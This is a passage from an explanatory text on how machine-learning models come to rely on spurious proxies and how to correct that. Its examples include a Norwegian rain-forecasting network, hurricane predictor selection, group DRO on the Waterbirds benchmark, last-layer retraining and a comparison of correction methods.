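1. Take every day in the test data with a tracked low in a fixed region west of Norway, including days when the coast stayed dry. If there are several lows, use the deepest.
2. Record the low's central pressure and position, the onshore wind 1.5 km up, and the moisture flow from ERA5.
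3. Pair each deep low with a shallower one in a similar position and with nearly the same onshore wind.
4. Compare the average same-day forecast for the deep lows with that for the shallow ones, after correcting for the extra weight that training gave to heavy-rain days.
5. Compare the share of days with heavy rain in the same two groups.

Suppose heavy rain followed 30 per cent of the deep lows and 20 per cent of the shallow ones. A network that forecast 32 and 19 per cent would be giving depth about the right weight. Forecasts of 45 and 10 per cent would show too much reliance on depth, at least under the present climate. The tester would need to allow for uncertainty by resampling whole storms, since three days of the same storm aren't three independent cases.

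The most direct test of the original suspicion compares deep lows that left the coast dry with shallow lows that brought heavy rain. For each pair of one deep and one shallow low, the tester checks which received the higher forecast. If the shallow low did in fewer than half of the pairs, the network is ranking these storms by depth more than by where their rain falls.

Even an ideal network would do worse than usual on these pairs, because the tester has picked them by their outcome. The tester therefore needs a baseline for comparison, such as a simple regression that uses only the onshore wind and the depth of the low. If the network ranks the pairs less accurately than the regression does, it fails to use information in its inputs.

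The main obstacle is likely to be the small number of shallow storms. There were roughly 146 heavy-rain days in 2017–2024, and about 5 per cent of the cyclones matched to the network's predictions were presumably shallower than 991 hPa, which suggests only about seven such storms. The true number may be higher, because the matches depend on the network's relevance maps, which would miss shallow storms if the network gives them little weight. A tester should count the shallow storms in the cyclone catalogue instead.

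The tester can get more cases by dividing all 46 years into blocks and training a new network for each block on the remaining years. Each network then forecasts the block it was not trained on, so the tester can use all 840 heavy-rain days. This tests the training method instead of the published network, but similar networks trained on slightly different years should behave much like it.

The recorded moisture flow helps explain any false alarms. Deep winter storms can bring strong onshore winds with fairly dry air, and a network without moisture maps can't easily distinguish them from moist storms. If the network weights depth correctly among storms with the same wind but still raises false alarms when the air is dry, the likely cause is the lack of moisture data. If it raises false alarms for deep storms with offshore winds, it failed to use information in the wind maps.

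## What to do once a proxy is found

The remedy depends on why the model relies on the proxy and on what the developer can measure or label. For example, a network that predicts rain needs moisture data if it raises false alarms when the air is dry. If the false alarms occur for storms with offshore winds, it needs different training.

| Situation | Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
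| The inputs lack the driver or measure it badly | Add or improve the measurement | Data on the driver, both in training and in use |
| The proxy is a separate input | Drop it and retrain | Nothing more |
| The proxy is mixed in with the driver | Reweight the training data | A proxy label for every training case |
| As above, but proxy labels are scarce | Retrain only the last layer | Proxy labels for a small, balanced set |
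| The proxy has a known position | Penalise reliance on that position | A mask marking it |
| The correlation will probably hold | Keep the proxy, limit use and monitor | Outcomes from cases in use |

If the label itself is the proxy, as medical costs were for illness, none of these remedies helps, and the developer has to train on a better label.

### Measuring the driver better

A developer can make a model rely less on a proxy by measuring the driver more accurately, without changing the proxy. In the earlier linear example, the best model gives the proxy a weight of 0.47 because its measurement of the driver is noisy. Cutting the variance of that noise from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the proxy's weight to 0.17. If the correlation then vanishes in use, the model's error is 0.14 instead of 0.64.

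It can be hard to know what to add when there are hundreds of candidates. Ganesh, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, searched for additions to SHIPS, a linear regression model that American forecasters use to predict how much a hurricane will strengthen or weaken. They used *causal discovery*, which tries to infer from data which variables directly affect which others:

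1. Take 214 candidate predictors from ERA5 for 216 Atlantic storms, and line the storms up by the time of their lowest pressure.
2. Measure each candidate's correlation with the later change in wind speed after accounting for other predictors. Discard the candidate if little correlation remains, since a confounder or an intermediate variable probably explains it.
3. Repeat with stricter and looser thresholds, train a regression on each resulting set of predictors, and keep the set that works best on storms left out of the training.
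4. Do this for seven different splits of the storms, and shortlist new predictors that appear in at least four of the seven best sets.

This produced six additions. Three measure wind shear in the lower and middle atmosphere, two measure humidity near the surface, and one measures potential vorticity (a quantity that combines the air's spin and stability) about 5 km up.

Ganesh and colleagues first tested the six additions using only the weather at the start of each forecast. They then applied the screening that SHIPS developers use for any new predictor, and three passed. They trained the operational model on storms from 1982–2021, once with those three and once without, and compared the two versions on storms from 2022–2024 using only information that forecasters would have had at the time.

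| Model with the added predictors | Up to 3 days ahead | More than 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, starting weather only | Better than without them | Worse, and at 5 days worse than predicting the average change |
| Neural network, starting weather only | Better | Better |
| Operational SHIPS | Slightly better | Better, with the largest gains |

The operational gains were statistically significant only at lead times of five to seven days, and at the lenient 90 per cent level. The sample shrank from 794 forecasts at 12 hours to 114 at seven days, because few storms last that long. Ganesh and colleagues think the gains grew with lead time because operational SHIPS also receives a physical model's forecast of the storm's surroundings, an input the earlier tests left out.

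This is good evidence that the search found useful predictors, but weaker evidence that it found causes. The operational test did not compare these predictors with three chosen by ordinary correlation. The method also can't account for unmeasured confounders, and the researchers describe its output as a plausible approximation of the true causal relationships. One of the three successful predictors is humidity within 500 km of the storm's centre. The neural network linked higher humidity there to less strengthening, the opposite of what meteorologists expect. The researchers suggest that the network was using the contrast between inner and outer humidity, but the predictor might also be a new proxy.

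The developer of the Norwegian rain network doesn't need to search, because moisture transport is an obvious candidate. Adding it might not be enough, since a model can still learn to rely on an easy proxy when the driver is among its inputs. The developer should therefore repeat the tests for reliance on depth after retraining.

### Dropping the proxy

If the proxy is a separate input, such as a hospital code in a table of patient records, a developer can delete it and retrain the model. Retraining matters because the old weights were learned with the proxy present.

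Dropping the proxy lowers accuracy for as long as the correlation holds, even if the model is retrained. Dropping it is still worthwhile if the correlation is likely to fall below the break-even value. The developer should also look for other inputs that carry the same information, as upper-air temperature did when researchers removed humidity from the convection network.

### Waterbirds

The background of a photograph cannot be deleted like a column of a table. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the benchmark researchers most often use for this problem, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the proxy, because 95 per cent of waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds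 are on land.

The target and the proxy together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to score the rare groups. The table gives results for a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
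| Every group sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The average here weights each group by its share of the training set. Someone who looked only at the average column would pick standard training, even though it misclassifies more than a third of the birds in its worst group.

### Reweighting the groups

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

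minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the emphasis gradually:

1. Label every training case with its target and its proxy, and sort the cases into groups.
2. Give each group the same weight, q_g.
3. Pick a group at random, draw a case from it, and compute the loss.
4. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η · loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
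5. Adjust the network using the case's gradient multiplied by its group's weight, and return to step 3.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2, and η is 0.1. If the losses don't change, then after ten cases from each group the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.14 and 0.86.

Group DRO fails if the network can memorise the rare cases. With ordinary settings, the networks classified nearly every training picture correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group. On a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour was the target and gender the proxy, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1 per cent with or without group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the memorising, and group DRO then reached 86.7 per cent. The same penalty with standard training gave 37.8 per cent, so the improvement required both changes.

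Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on Waterbirds. But it failed on a language task in which words such as "never" tended to accompany contradictions. Its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 per cent, slightly below the 66.4 per cent from standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7 per cent.

Both methods need a proxy label for every training case, but not for cases in use. The labels can be imperfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the worst of the original groups. On Waterbirds, they chose the settings using a balanced validation set, and they warn that this would be harder without one.

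Like dropping the proxy, reweighting raises the error wherever the old correlation still holds. In the linear example, reweighting the data until the proxy and driver are uncorrelated gives the proxy a weight of zero and raises that error from 0.21 to 0.33. Reweighting can also distort predicted probabilities, as the extra weight on heavy-rain days did in the Norwegian network.

That network would be a difficult case for group DRO. If about 5 per cent of the roughly 550 heavy-rain days in its training years came from shallow lows, the smallest group would have fewer than 30 cases, about half as many as the smallest group in Waterbirds.

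### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. If so, the fault is mostly in the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a score. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed correcting only that layer, a method they call deep feature reweighting. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure:

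1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Assemble a balanced set with the same number of cases from every group, preferably cases that the network has not seen.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

This is quick and needs proxy labels only for the balanced set. Delzer and Bender report that Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data and got results similar to group DRO's.

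Retraining the last layer can't help if the network never learned what drives the target. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks given one simple feature and many complex ones ignored the complex ones completely, so a new last layer would have only the simple feature to use. A developer can check whether the network learned the driver by training a new last layer on balanced data and scoring it on each group.

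### Penalising reliance on the proxy

If the proxy always appears in a known place, such as the corner of an X-ray, the developer can mark that region and penalise the network for giving it relevance. A simple version of the penalised loss is

loss + λ · Σ m_i R_i²

where R_i is the attribution score of pixel *i*, m_i is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires a mask for each image, or one mask for all of them if the position never changes. It can't separate a storm's depth from its path, because both involve the same part of the chart. Nor does it help when the proxy shows up across most of the image, as the hospital did in the pneumonia X-rays.

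A related method penalises a pattern in the network's activations instead of a region:

1. Take cases from a single class and label whether each contains the proxy.
2. At a chosen layer, subtract the average activations without the proxy from the average with it. The difference, **v**, is the proxy's direction.
3. Continue training with an added penalty, λ(∇f · **v**)², where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to those activations. The penalty is large when moving along **v** would change the score.

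The first step uses a single class because **v** would otherwise also contain the difference between the classes. A variant that needs less computation removes the component along **v** from every case, but it assumes that the driver's direction is perpendicular to the proxy's. The directions for storm depth and moisture flow are probably not exactly perpendicular.

### A comparison with very little data

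Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods in conditions much harsher than those of Waterbirds. They used these tasks:

- judging the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the proxy
- recognising smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the proxy
- recognising blond hair, with gender as the proxy
- finding cancer in lymph-node slides from two hospitals, with each hospital's colour cast as the proxy
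- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the proxy

For each of the first four, they made two datasets. In one, the proxy matched the class in 98 per cent of cases. In the other, only one class was strongly linked to the proxy. Each of these eight datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. They used the follicle images unchanged as the ninth dataset.

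The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no proxy labels. A generative model edits each image slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered only the proxy, so the edited image goes into the training set with its original label.

The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over the nine datasets, using the versions that gave correct proxy labels to the methods that need them.

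| Correction | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Proxy's direction removed | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on the proxy's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Edited images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Edited images gave the highest mean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of the cancer task they didn't improve mean accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. The researchers looked at the edited slides and couldn't tell why.

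At least one method had some success on every dataset, but on the harder versions of the smile and hair tasks, no method got worst-group accuracy above 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two classes. On the two versions of the hair task, edited images raised the mean accuracy by 6.4 and 11.0 points, while no other method gained more than 2.4.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Bender helped devise the winning method. Its "expert" was a network trained on balanced data, so the method benefited indirectly from data that the others never had. The last-layer method learned only from cases the network had already seen, and in most of the tests the network already classified all 32 images in its balanced set correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that was already trained. All the networks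 started from random weights, unlike the pretrained ones that Sagawa and colleagues used. With a few hundred labelled exceptions and a pretrained network, the ranking could be quite different.

In the experiments, the validation scores used to choose between corrected models were often a poor guide to test scores, especially for methods with many settings. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries 20 settings that all produce guessing models should expect about five to look perfect. Collecting more exceptions to the proxy may therefore help more than switching methods, since developers can use them both to train the model and to choose it.

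Delzer and Bender also tried to get the proxy labels automatically by clustering relevance maps. This worked reliably only for the squares. In the hair task, the maps often clustered by background colour instead of gender, and for one small group of smile images, 20 per cent of the labels were right.

### When a correction causes a new problem

Li and colleagues warn in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that removing one proxy can make a model rely more on another. Suppose the linear example has two proxies, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the driver but otherwise independent. The best model gives each a weight of 0.34. If the developer removes one and retrains, the weight on the other rises to 0.47. If the remaining proxy's correlation with the driver later vanishes, the error is 0.64, compared with 0.38 if the developer had kept both. After a correction, the developer therefore needs to run subgroup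 tests for every proxy they can think of, including the one just removed.

A correction can also depend on details of the data it was tuned on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds and left the four groups otherwise the same. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. On coloured handwritten digits, a similar change badly hurt last-layer retraining. The paper proposes its own method for such changes, which created an incentive to choose a test that other methods would fail. Still, the test is realistic, because a new hospital could easily have a different mix of patients among those with an untreated collapsed lung.

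*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang and colleagues, raises the same concern about medical sites, where a correction tuned at one site may not work at another. Developers should keep at least one site out of the tuning and use it only to test the corrected model.

### Keeping the proxy

If the proxy improves predictions and its correlation is likely to last, keeping it may be the best choice. The developer should state where the correlation holds and restrict the model to those conditions. A rain forecaster could rely on the network for most storms and switch to a physical model when a deep low's winds blow away from the coast.

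Restricting a model to the cases it handles well is pointless if that excludes the people who need it. The collapsed-lung network, for example, worked best on patients with chest drains, whom doctors had already treated. Sometimes it is easier to change how people collect the data than to retrain the model. Doctors can avoid the false alarms that ink markings caused by photographing moles before marking them.

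Keeping a proxy is also risky when the model's output affects the proxy, as the convection network's rain output affected the humidity it relied on. The correlation in stored data is then weak evidence of the correlation when the model is in use.

Monitoring has to include outcomes. A hospital can easily track how many of its X-rays show a token, but the link between the token and pneumonia could change while that number stays the same. In the linear example, the average product of the proxy and the target estimates their correlation, because all the variables have a mean of zero and the target's noise averages out. If that average settles below the break-even value of 0.57, the developer should switch to the model without the proxy, ideally trained in advance.

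How soon monitoring gives a warning depends on how often informative cases occur. Suppose 30 per cent of deep lows near Norway bring heavy rain, and a change in storm paths lowers this to 20 per cent. The drop would be twice its standard error after about 80 deep lows, or nearly three years if there are 30 a year. Comparing the network with a physical model on every deep low would give an earlier warning, because forecasters could see that the two forecasts increasingly disagree before they had observed enough wet and dry days.
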